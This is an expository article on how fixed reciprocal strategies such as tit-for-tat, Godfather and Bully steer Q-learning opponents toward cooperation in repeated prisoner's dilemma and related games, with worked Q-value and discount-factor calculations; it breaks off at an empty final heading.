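# Steering a Q-learning opponent with reciprocal reward and punishment in repeated two-player games

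## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Q-learning opponent

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice every round and collect a payoff each time. If one player is a program that learns from its payoffs, the other player can influence what the program learns by answering each of its moves with one that raises or lowers its next payoff. Can a player with a fixed strategy teach a learning opponent to cooperate this way, using only moves in the game?

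Littman and Stone took up the question in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001), with auctions in mind. In the US government's auctions of radio spectrum, the law treats explicit talk between bidders as collusion, but bidders found a way to threaten one another through their bids. A bidder who went after a rival's licence could expect the rival to drive up the price of his own. Such a threat works only if the other side can tell what triggers the retaliation, believes that it will come, and can work out that provoking it would leave it worse off. In Littman and Stone's setup, a simple learning program, the "follower", faces a player with a fixed rule, the "leader". More descriptive names are the learner, which adapts by trial and error, and the reciprocal player, which uses its fixed rule to reward or punish the learner's last move.

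### One round and many

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and the pair of choices fixes what each of them earns. With the usual numbers the payoffs are these, the row player's first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

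The four payoffs are T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. Here T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S, and the textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* adds a second condition, 2R > T + S. This ensures that when the game repeats, steady cooperation earns more than taking turns exploiting each other. Players who took turns would each earn 5 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 per round they would earn by cooperating.

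The auctions fit the same pattern. In an example from Littman and Stone, two bidders value each of two items at $4. Each can bid on one item, a different one for each bidder, or on both. An item with one bidder sells for $1, for a profit of $3. An item with two bidders sells for $3 to one of them at random, so each makes 50 cents on it on average. Each bidder therefore makes $3 if each bids on one item, and an average of $1 if each bids on both. If only one of them bids on both, that bidder averages $3.50 and the other 50 cents.

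In a single round, defection is the dominant move, meaning that it earns more whatever the opponent does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, each earns 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

Repeating the game doesn't change these payoffs, but it lets the opponent's next move depend on the player's current one. Suppose the opponent answers a defection by defecting in the following round. A player who defects still gets 5 now, but then chooses between 1 and 0 in the next round, where a cooperator would have chosen between 5 and 3. The opponent can therefore reward cooperation and punish defection using only the ordinary moves of the game. This works only if the players don't know in advance which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in a known final round, so both players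 defect there. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

The simplest rule that rewards and punishes in this way is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Axelrod recalled in *How to Promote Cooperation* that he got the idea from reading about computer chess tournaments. He invited experts to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, Anatol Rapoport's entry, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63 strategies, many of them designed to beat it. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's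 second tournament*, revived the surviving code and reran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns, and a more elaborate relative of it, by Otto Borufsen, won 31 per cent. When they added newer strategies, they found that the original line-up had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat.

Even a clear tournament win would not show whether a rule teaches its opponents. Axelrod scored each program by its average payoff against a field of others, and a rule can score well without changing any opponent's habits. To find out whether it changes them, we need to specify exactly how the opponent learns.

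### How a Q-learner learns

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is among the oldest methods of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving rewards. A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each state (each situation it can tell apart) and a column for each action. The entry for action a in state x, called the Q-value Q(x, a), estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterward.

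The repeated prisoner's dilemma has two actions, and a convenient state is the learner's own previous move. The Q-table then has four entries. The learner observes only the state, its own move, its payoff and the next state. It has no copy of the payoff matrix and no model of its opponent.

"Discounted" refers to the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for every round of delay. The total it estimates is

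r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the payoff of the present round, r₁ that of the next, and so on. A payoff of 3 in every round for ever has the value 3/(1 − γ), which is 30 at γ = 0.9, 6 at γ = 0.5 and just 3 at γ = 0, where only the present round counts. A single payoff of 3 that lies ten rounds ahead is worth about 1.05 at γ = 0.9 and practically nothing at γ = 0.5.

One can read γ as patience or as the probability of another round. A player who values all payoffs equally, but faces a 10% chance after each round that the game ends, should weigh them exactly as a player with γ = 0.9 does. Knight and colleagues quote the announced rules of Axelrod's second tournament as giving each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.997 on the second reading.

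After each round the learner changes one entry of its table, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

new Q(x, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(x, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(y, b)]

Here r is the payoff just received, y is the state that follows, and max Q(y, b) is the highest entry in the row for y. The square bracket is a new estimate of the action's value, which combines the observed payoff with the table's current estimate of later payoffs. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards this new estimate.

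Take a learner with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 in the middle of a game against tit-for-tat, with this table (the numbers are made up for illustration):

| Learner's previous move | Value of C now | Value of D now |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 20 | 21 |
| **D** | 16 | 15 |

The learner cooperated last time, so tit-for-tat cooperates now. Defection has the higher entry in the first row, so the learner defects and earns 5. Its previous move is now D, and the best entry in that row is 16. The new estimate is 5 + 0.9 × 16 = 19.4, so the entry for defecting goes from 21 to 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 19.4 = 20.84. The entry falls even though 5 is the highest payoff in the game, because defecting led to a worse state.

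In the next round, tit-for-tat defects, and the learner cooperates (16 is more than 15) and earns 0. But it is back in the better state, so the new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 20.84 = 18.76, and the entry for cooperating after a defection rises from 16 to about 16.28. A punishment in one round affects the estimate for the move that provoked it through the value of the next state, which is scaled by γ. At γ = 0 that term vanishes from the bracket and only the immediate payoffs count, so defecting for 5 is better than cooperating for 3.

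A learner that always took the action with the higher entry could get stuck. If every entry starts at zero and the learner happens to defect in its first two moves against tit-for-tat, both entries for defection rise above zero while both entries for cooperation stay at zero. The learner then keeps defecting forever, earning 1 point per round, and never learns what cooperation would have earned.

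The usual remedy is to choose a move at random with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise take the move with the highest entry. Littman and Stone set ε to 0.1. Since a random choice between two moves picks the preferred one half the time, their learners departed from it in about one round in twenty. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) instead defines ε as the probability of choosing the lower-valued move, so the same ε produces twice as many departures.

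### What the learner is sure to find, and when

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries of the table converge, with probability 1, to the true values under the best policy, a policy being a rule that assigns an action to each state. Once the entries are right, picking the highest one in each row is the best the learner can do. The theorem has conditions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the learner observes which one it is in. The average payoff and the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and action. (The technical name for such a world is a Markov decision process.)
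- Payoffs are bounded, and the learner stores its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each state and action.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the learning rates it uses over time add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

The last condition requires α to shrink, but not too fast. If the rates had a finite sum, the updates might be too small in total to correct a badly wrong starting value. If their squares had an infinite sum, chance variation in the payoffs could keep the entry from ever settling. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both parts of the condition.

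Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one round the learner has played, with its state, action, payoff, next state and learning rate α. The cards are stacked in order on top of a bottom card that holds the starting table. To take an action, a player searches down from the top for the first card with the current state and chosen action, then tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's payoff, moves to its next state, and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the starting value and stops. Watkins and Dayan showed that the learner's Q-values at any moment are exactly the best values attainable in this game. As the deck grows, its average payoffs and transitions approach those of the real world,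 so the Q-values approach the true ones.

The convergence result for Q-learning is secure. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives the first computer-checked proof, for a learner that draws its actions from a fixed policy. But the result only concerns the limit and does not give the number of rounds needed to converge. Experimenters also tend to break the last condition by keeping the learning rate α constant; Littman and Stone held it at 0.1. This does little harm against tit-for-tat, which is deterministic, so the same move in the same state always brings the same payoff and next state, and there is no noise for a falling rate to average out.

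All of this concerns one agent in a world that follows fixed laws, but a repeated game has two agents. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains when the one-agent result carries over. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the opponent becomes part of the environment that determines how payoffs and states follow from actions. The best policy in that environment is then the best response to that opponent, the strategy that earns the most against it. Tit-for-tat is about the smallest example possible. It repeats the learner's last move, so the environment has two states, and a learner that can see its own previous move knows which one it is in. If the opponent's rule keeps track of more than this, the learner has to see more as well.

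The convergence guarantee no longer holds when the opponent changes its strategy. The payoff that follows a given move in a given state can then change too, so the table has no fixed set of true values to converge to. Its averages combine rounds against different strategies and need not describe any of them. A learner may still track a slow change fairly well, but no theorem of this kind guarantees it. Two Q-learners playing each other always face this problem, although Bertrand and colleagues proved that a learner playing a copy of itself can reach cooperation from suitable starting values.

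The reciprocal player benefits from never adapting. Because its rule is fixed, the learner faces the kind of environment in which Q-learning works, and the reciprocal player only has to choose a rule against which cooperation is the best response. Tit-for-tat is such a rule for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 if the learner's discount factor γ is above two-thirds.

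## How the reciprocal player chooses its rewards and punishments

Tit-for-tat can copy the opponent because, in the prisoner's dilemma, both players have the same two moves and defecting is the one that hurts the other player. In other games the reciprocal player has to work out which move hurts the opponent. Stone and Littman's *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games* gives an example from the spectrum auctions. Bidder A is winning licence 37 for $1 million and competing with bidder B for licence 63. B then bids $1.1 million on licence 37 and $13,000,037 on licence 63. With the first bid, B threatens to take licence 37 from A, and the last two digits of the second bid identify that licence.

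Littman and Stone proposed a rule for choosing moves that reward or punish the opponent in any two-player game. They called it Godfather because it makes the opponent an offer it can't refuse.

### The Godfather rule

The rule starts from each player's security level, the payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. To find it, one looks for the strategy with the best worst case, which may be a random mix of moves. Linear programming does this for a game of any size. In a two-player game, the security level is also the lowest average payoff to which the opponent can hold the player, so it measures the harshest punishment available. The reciprocal player then proceeds as follows:

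1. Compute both players' security levels.
2. Find a pair of moves, one for each player, that gives both of them more than their security levels. Littman and Stone call this a targetable pair.
3. Play one's own half of the pair in the first round.
4. If the opponent played its half in the last round, play one's own half again. If it played anything else, play the strategy that holds it to its security level.

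Stone and Littman illustrate this with a game in which the reciprocal player picks the row and the learner picks the column (the reciprocal player's payoff comes first):

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 4 | 2, 1 | 6, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 1 | 2, 5 | 9, 2 |

The reciprocal player's security level is 2, because Bottom always gives it at least 2 and the learner can hold it to 2 by playing Middle. The learner's security level is 19/7, or about 2.71, which it gets against either row by playing Left with probability 4/7 and Middle with probability 3/7. Only Top and Right, with payoffs of 6 and 3, give both players more than their security levels, so they form the targetable pair. To punish the learner, the reciprocal player plays Top with probability 4/7 and Bottom with probability 3/7, which holds the learner to an average of at most 19/7 whichever column it plays.

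Even with a targetable pair, complying may not be the learner's best response. In this game the learner can answer Top with Left and earn 4. If it plays Right in the next round, it earns about 2.57 against the punishing mix, and because Right is its half of the pair, the reciprocal player goes back to Top. By alternating, the learner averages about 3.29 a round, more than the 3 it would get by complying. The reciprocal player would have to punish for at least four rounds, whatever the learner did in the meantime, to make deviating unprofitable even for a very patient learner.

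One round of punishment is enough only if twice the target payoff exceeds the payoff for deviating plus the payoff for returning to the target action during the punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, this condition is 2R > T + S. A later definition of such strategies, in *Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014), includes the missing requirement that the retaliation leave the other player with no profit from deviating.

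### The rule in four games

Littman and Stone tried the rule in four games with two moves each. All four pay 3 to each player for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and differ only in what the players get when one cooperates and the other defects. The games are symmetric, so one player's payoffs describe the whole matrix:

| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Cooperate with a defector (S) | Defect on a cooperator (T) | Both defect (P) | Security level |
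|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Assurance | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deadlock | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees a player a payoff of at least 1, while cooperating guarantees only 0, so the security level is 1. Mutual cooperation is the only pair of moves that gives both players more than this. Godfather punishes by defecting, which limits the learner to a payoff of at most 1, whereas it could earn 5 against a cooperator. With mutual cooperation as its target and defection as its punishment, Godfather is exactly tit-for-tat.

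In **Chicken**, two drivers head straight at each other, and cooperating means swerving. Each driver's security level is 1.5, which swerving guarantees, whereas driving on guarantees only 1. A driver who swerves alone gets exactly the security level, so mutual cooperation is again the only targetable pair. If the reciprocal player defects, the learner can get at most 1.5.

In **assurance**, matching the other player matters more than cooperating. Defecting is safe because it guarantees a payoff of at least 1, and a player whose opponent defects can get at most 1. The reciprocal player aims for mutual cooperation and punishes by defecting.

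In **deadlock**, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Mutual cooperation gives both players a payoff of more than 2. Even if the reciprocal player defects, which is its harshest punishment, a learner that cooperates still gets 2. The threat of punishment adds little because the learner already has no reason to defect.

Godfather thus makes the same moves as tit-for-tat in all four games, and in all four a single round of punishment is enough for a sufficiently patient learner. The games differ in what punishing does to the punisher. The next table compares its payoff in a punishing round with what it would have earned by cooperating:

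| Game | If the learner cooperates in that round | If the learner defects again |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 instead of 3 | 1 instead of 0 |
| Chicken | 3.5 instead of 3 | 1 instead of 1.5 |
| Assurance | 2 instead of 3 | 1 instead of 0 |
| Deadlock | 0 instead of 3 | 1 instead of 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing always raises Godfather's own payoff in that round. In chicken, Godfather loses half a point by punishing in each round in which the learner keeps defecting. A player maximising its payoff in the current round would swerve, but Godfather picks the move that minimises the learner's payoff, even when this lowers its own. In deadlock, punishing always lowers Godfather's payoff, and because a Q-learner sometimes defects at random, Godfather keeps losing points to punish moves that the learner had no incentive to repeat.

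Punishing an opponent can reduce the punisher's own payoff far more outside these small matrices. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studies a self-driving car that meets a human driver at a one-lane bridge. The car's harshest punishment is to block the bridge indefinitely, which also stops the car from getting across. The paper instead computes the punishment that lowers the car's payoff least while keeping the human's payoff below a chosen cap.

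### Bully, which commits to one move

Littman and Stone's other rule, Bully, doesn't react to the learner at all. It plays one move for ever and lets the learner adapt. If M₁ is Bully's payoff matrix and M₂ the learner's, Bully plays the move

i\* = argmax over i of M₁(i, j\*(i)), where j\*(i) = argmax over j of M₂(i, j)

For each of its moves i, Bully works out the learner's best reply j\*(i), then commits to the move that gives Bully the highest payoff against that reply. If the learner has several equally good replies, Bully assumes the learner will choose the one that is worst for Bully.

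In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner's best reply to either move is to defect. Bully would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it defects. In chicken, Bully would get 1.5 by cooperating, because the learner would then defect. It would get 3.5 by defecting, because the learner would then cooperate, so Bully defects. In assurance, the learner matches Bully's move, so Bully cooperates and gets 3. Bully also cooperates in deadlock, where the learner cooperates either way and Bully would get 0 by defecting.

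Bully repeats a single move, so its payoff is limited by the learner's best reply to that move. A player that threatens punishment can sometimes earn more. In the two-by-three game above, the learner would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Middle, so Bully plays Bottom and earns 2, its security level. A reciprocal player with a long enough punishment could earn 6 in the same game. In chicken, however, Bully aims for 3.5 and Godfather for only 3.

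Bully also depends on its opponent adapting. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, extended it to random mixes of moves and ran a tournament over many repeated games. The extended Bully did well against learning programs and poorly against fixed ones, and both the original and extended versions finished near last when they played themselves. In chicken, for example, two Bullies crash every round and earn 1 each, while two Godfathers cooperate and earn 3 each.

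### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

Godfather uses the folk theorem, an old result about Nash equilibria in repeated games. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The theorem applies to any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by some sequence of moves and that gives each of them more than its security level. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game has those payoffs.

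*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a short proof of this classical version. Both players follow the agreed sequence until one deviates, and the other then holds the deviator to its security level forever. The deviator gains once but loses in every later round, so a patient player loses more than it gains. Godfather uses the same threat but withdraws it as soon as the learner complies. This suits a learner that explores, because under permanent punishment its first random defection would leave it no way back to the target.

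The theorem covers sequences of moves as well as single pairs, and sequences sometimes give higher payoffs. In the version of chicken that Powers and Shoham use, two players who both yield get 2 each, but if only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. If they take turns yielding, each averages 2.5. Some games have no targetable pair. According to a theorem in Stone and Littman's slides, these games have either an equilibrium that gives both players at least their security levels, or a fixed sequence of two pairs of moves that threats can enforce. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, later showed that a computer can find threat-based equilibria efficiently.

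The theorem's weakness is that it allows a wide range of outcomes. Garrido-Merchán works it out for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two patient players can sustain average payoffs of 3 each, or about 4.3 for one and 1.01 for the other, which is roughly what they would get if one exploited the other in two rounds out of three and both cooperated in the rest. Knowing that two programs reached an equilibrium of this game is therefore not very informative. The theorem identifies strategies that are stable once both players use them, but it doesn't establish whether players who learn by trial and error will ever arrive at them.

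*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proved something close to a folk theorem for two Q-learners. With enough patience and memory, the pair can settle with high probability on almost any payoffs that give each player more than the level its opponent can hold it to without randomising. But the proof assumes that their Q-values start near those of the equilibrium that gives these payoffs, and how near they have to be is still an open question.

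Starting values mattered even in a harmony game, where cooperating is always better, as in deadlock. In the simulations of *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026), pairs of Q-learners that started from zero mostly learned to cooperate unconditionally, while other starting values led most pairs to other strategies. How learners explore can also matter. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) analysed players who form beliefs about each other, test them, and explore less when they expect to do well. In the long run, these players spend most of their time near equilibria in which the worse-off player does as well as possible.

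A fixed reciprocal player removes much of this uncertainty because it has already chosen the target, so the learner only has to find a best response.

### What the reciprocal player has to know and do

A Q-learner can start with no knowledge of the game, but Godfather needs both payoff matrices. It uses its own to judge whether a target is worth having and the learner's to find the move that punishes the learner. A mistake about the learner's payoffs can make the threat fail. If the learner actually received 4 from mutual defection, the punishment would give it a higher payoff than the target. Powers and Shoham also assume known games. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2010) studies the harder case in which a program sees the other players' actions but not their payoffs.

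Godfather also has to see what the learner did. Each half of a targetable pair is a single definite move, so observing one move is enough to detect a deviation. This would not work if the target were a random mix, because a player following the mix and a player deviating from it can make the same move in a given round. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a statistical test that triggers punishment once enough evidence of deviation has built up. One of its two tests limits the risk of ever punishing an innocent player, but it only deters players who deviate in the same way every round. The other deters any deviation but does not limit the risk of false punishment over the whole game.

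Finally, the reciprocal player has to carry out its punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that a player may not want to punish once the other has deviated, and a rational opponent that foresees this will ignore the threat. They solve the problem for two-player games by having both players punish each other for a set number of rounds after any deviation. Godfather avoids the problem because it is a fixed program, which punishes in chicken even while it loses half a point a round by doing so.

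A Q-learner learns only from the payoffs it receives, so the reciprocal player has to carry out its punishments, and they have to change the learner's behavior. Otherwise the reciprocal player lowers its own payoff for no gain. Littman and Stone noted that a learner might therefore benefit from convincing a reciprocal player that the learner is too limited to be worth threatening.

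## Why a learner that values the future comes to cooperate

Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the learner's last move, so we can calculate the value of every course of action against it and predict what a Q-learner will do if its estimates become accurate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the learner's eventual behavior depends only on its discount factor γ.

### Two states and four values

The learner is in state C if it cooperated in the last round and in state D if it defected. Tit-for-tat is about to cooperate in state C and about to defect in state D. The learner's move brings it a payoff and also becomes the next state:

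| State | Learner's move | Tit-for-tat's move | Learner's payoff | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | C | R = 3 | C |
| C | D | C | T = 5 | D |
| D | C | D | S = 0 | C |
| D | D | D | P = 1 | D |

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, so the game starts in state C. The table is deterministic and stays the same as the learner learns, so the learner faces an ordinary one-player decision problem.

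Remembering more than its own last move would not help the learner against tit-for-tat. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) gave the learner four states, one for each combination of the two players' last moves. States that differed only in tit-for-tat's last move had equal values, because that move has no effect on tit-for-tat's next one. A learner with no memory can't distinguish the two states given by its own last move, so what follows does not apply to it.

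The true Q-values satisfy the Bellman equations, which set each value equal to the payoff now plus the discounted value of the best that can follow. If V(C) and V(D) are the higher of the two Q-values in each state, and Q(x, a) has the state written first, the equations are:

Q(C, C) = R + γV(C)

Q(C, D) = T + γV(D)

Q(D, C) = S + γV(C)

Q(D, D) = P + γV(D)

A simple way to solve these equations is to guess the best move in each state, calculate the resulting values, and check that the guessed moves have the higher values. The equations have only one solution when γ is below 1, so a guess that passes the check is correct.

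With γ = 0.9, we can guess that the learner should cooperate in both states. In state C it then earns 3 every round, so Q(C, C) = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. In state D it earns 0 once and returns to state C, so Q(D, C) = 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27. Defecting in state C earns 5 and leads to state D, so Q(C, D) = 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3. Defecting in state D gives Q(D, D) = 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3.

| State | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
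|---|---|---|
| **C** | 30 | 29.3 |
| **D** | 27 | 25.3 |

Cooperating has the higher value in both rows, so the guess was right.

In state D, the learner cooperates even though this predictably earns it 0, because cooperating is the only way back to state C. It has therefore not learned to play tit-for-tat itself. Usui and Ueda explain that if it did, then after defecting on a cooperator it would answer the punishment with another defection, and the two players would take turns exploiting each other indefinitely. A learner that simply cooperates takes the punishment once and then earns 3 a round. The drawback is that such a learner has no defence ready if its opponent changes strategy. Against a player that always defects, it would keep cooperating for 0 until its Q-values had fallen far enough for it to switch.

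### Present gain against future loss

The learner's advantage from cooperating in state C is 30 − 29.3 = 0.7. Defecting would bring it T instead of R, a gain of 2, but would put it in state D for the next round. There it would cooperate and get S instead of R, a loss of 3. After that it would be back in state C, just as if it had never defected. The only future cost is therefore that one loss, which the learner discounts once because it comes a round later:

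advantage of cooperating in state C = γ(R − S) − (T − R)

At γ = 0.9, this is 2.7 − 2 = 0.7. In state D, the future loss from defecting is the same, but the present gain is only P − S = 1, so the advantage of cooperating is 2.7 − 1 = 1.7.

The margin in state C is small compared with the values themselves. If the learner overestimated the value of state D by 0.8, or about 3 per cent, it would wrongly prefer to defect. At γ = 0.99 the advantage of cooperating rises to 0.97, but the value of cooperating rises to 300, so the values of the two actions differ by only about a third of a per cent. A very patient learner may therefore need more experience to learn that cooperating is better.

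### What less patient learners do

The advantage in state C disappears at γ = 2/3. Below that, the learner does better by defecting on a cooperator, but it may still do better by cooperating after a defection. Let Δ = V(C) − V(D), the amount by which state C is worth more than state D. Cooperating now adds γΔ to the learner's discounted future reward but reduces its immediate reward by 2 in state C and by 1 in state D. So the learner cooperates in state C if γΔ > 2, and in state D if γΔ > 1.

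The size of Δ depends on what the learner does, so each pattern of play needs its own check:

- If it always cooperates, Δ = R − S = 3. This pattern is best when 3γ is at least 2, so when γ is at least 2/3.
- If it defects in state C and cooperates in state D, then V(C) = 5 + γV(D) and V(D) = γV(C). Subtracting gives Δ = 5 − γΔ, or Δ = 5/(1 + γ). The product γΔ lies between 1 and 2 when γ lies between 1/4 and 2/3.
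- If it always defects, the two states differ only in the first payoff, so Δ = T − P = 4. This is best when 4γ is at most 1, so when γ is at most 1/4.

Leaving random exploration aside, the learner's play against tit-for-tat then looks like this:

| Discount factor | Learner's payoffs | Long-run average for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 2.5 |
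| Above 2/3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3 |

The alternating pattern exists because the learner gives up an immediate payoff of 2 by cooperating when tit-for-tat cooperates, but only 1 by cooperating when tit-for-tat defects. A moderately patient learner therefore defects when tit-for-tat cooperates, earning 5, and cooperates when tit-for-tat defects, which returns it to state C.

Garrido-Merchán solves the case γ = 0.6 by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equations repeatedly to a set of starting values until they converge. This gives V(C) = 7.8125 and V(D) = 4.6875, with defection best in state C and cooperation best in state D. The formulas above give the same values, since V(C) = 5/(1 − 0.6²) = 7.8125 and V(D) is 0.6 times that. From the start of the game, always cooperating is worth 7.5 and always defecting 6.5. Defecting once and then always cooperating is worth 5 + 0 + 0.36 × 7.5 =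 7.7, which is more than always cooperating, and alternating forever is worth more still. At γ = 0.8, always cooperating is best, worth 15 against 13.9 for alternating and 9 for always defecting.

At γ = 0.6 the learner thus averages 2.5 a round by alternating, when steady cooperation would earn it 3. Alternating maximises the discounted total it was built to maximise, so more training would not change its behaviour. To get steady cooperation from this learner, a reciprocal player would have to change its rule, for instance by punishing harder or for longer.

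### Other payoffs

The same comparisons give a general condition. A learner in state C that cooperates for ever gets R/(1 − γ). Alternating gets it (T + γS)/(1 − γ²), which is more if T − R exceeds γ(R − S). Defecting for ever gets it T + γP/(1 − γ), which is more if T − R exceeds γ(T − P). Steady cooperation is therefore a best response to tit-for-tat when

γ ≥ the larger of (T − R)/(R − S) and (T − R)/(T − P)

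In the running example, the two fractions are 2/3 and 1/2. The second is also the threshold against grim trigger, a rule of defecting forever after a single defection. The first is below 1 only if 2R > T + S, the second condition in the definition of the prisoner's dilemma.

This condition covers a learner that starts in state C and never leaves it by accident. Usui and Ueda solved the problem for general payoffs and showed that, when T + S is less than R + P, returning to cooperation after a defection requires a higher γ than continuing to cooperate. Suppose T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. The fractions are now 1/3 and 1/2, so a learner with γ = 0.6 keeps cooperating in state C. In state D, cooperating lowers its immediate payoff by 2, which is worthwhile only if γ is at least (P − S)/(R − S) = 2/3. With γ between 1/2 and 2/3, the learner does best by repeating its last move.

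A Q-learner makes random moves, so it would not stay in either state for good. It would slip from cooperation into defection about as often as it slipped back, and so would spend roughly half of its rounds in each. For the learner to cooperate from either state, γ(R − S) has to be at least as large as both T − R and P − S. The table applies this stricter test to the four games in which Littman and Stone tried their Godfather rule, which plays tit-for-tat in all of them:

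| Game | Gain from defecting on a cooperator (T − R) | Gain from defecting on a defector (P − S) | Loss one round later (R − S) | Learner cooperates in both states if γ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| Assurance | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Deadlock | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Learning to cooperate requires the most patience in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, a learner with γ below 1/3, even at γ = 0, alternates between driving straight and yielding, because yielding to a player that drives straight is the better move in that round. In assurance, an impatient learner has no reason to leave either state C or state D. Tit-for-tat cooperates first, so the learner starts in state C, but a random defection can leave it stuck in state D.

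### The donation game

In the donation game, a player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* presents this game as the most basic model of reciprocity. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* gives the payoffs in the usual notation as R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0.

Cooperating now lowers the learner's immediate payoff by c whatever the other player does, because T − R and P − S both equal c. The learner can't reduce this loss by choosing a particular round to make up for a defection, so the alternating pattern disappears and a single threshold remains. Against tit-for-tat, R − S = b, and the learner cooperates if γb > c.

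The simpler payoffs also simplify the analysis of a reciprocal player less strict than tit-for-tat. Suppose this player cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates and q after the learner defects. Its degree of reciprocity is the difference r = p − q. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, while a player that ignores the learner's moves has r = 0.

The learner's average payoff in any round has two separate parts. It receives bp or bq, depending on its last move, and it pays c if it cooperates now. A cooperative move therefore costs c at once and raises the average benefit in the next round by b(p − q), or rb. It has no other consequences, since the round after that depends on the learner's next move. Discounting the benefit by one round gives the condition for cooperation to pay:

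γ × r × b > c

The same result follows from the Bellman equations. Since the same move is best in both states, V(C) − V(D) is the difference in the benefit received, rb. The advantage of cooperating in either state is therefore γrb − c.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) derives the undiscounted condition, rb > c, for players that care about their average payoff over an endless game. If the learner cooperates in a fraction x of all rounds, the other player cooperates in a fraction q + rx. The learner's average payoff is then b(q + rx) − cx, which rises with x if rb > c. With discounting, the condition includes γ because the learner loses c when it cooperates but receives the benefit a round later.

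With b = 3 and c = 1, tit-for-tat can bring a learner to cooperate if γ is above 1/3. A reciprocal player with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 has r = 0.6 and can do so only if γ is above 0.56. If r is 1/3 or less, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The learner's choice depends on p and q only through their difference r, so raising both equally increases its payoff without making it more cooperative. For example, a player with p = 0.6 and q = 0 gives the learner the same incentive as one with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, but the learner earns 0.9 less per round against the first.

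### Patience and the chance of another round

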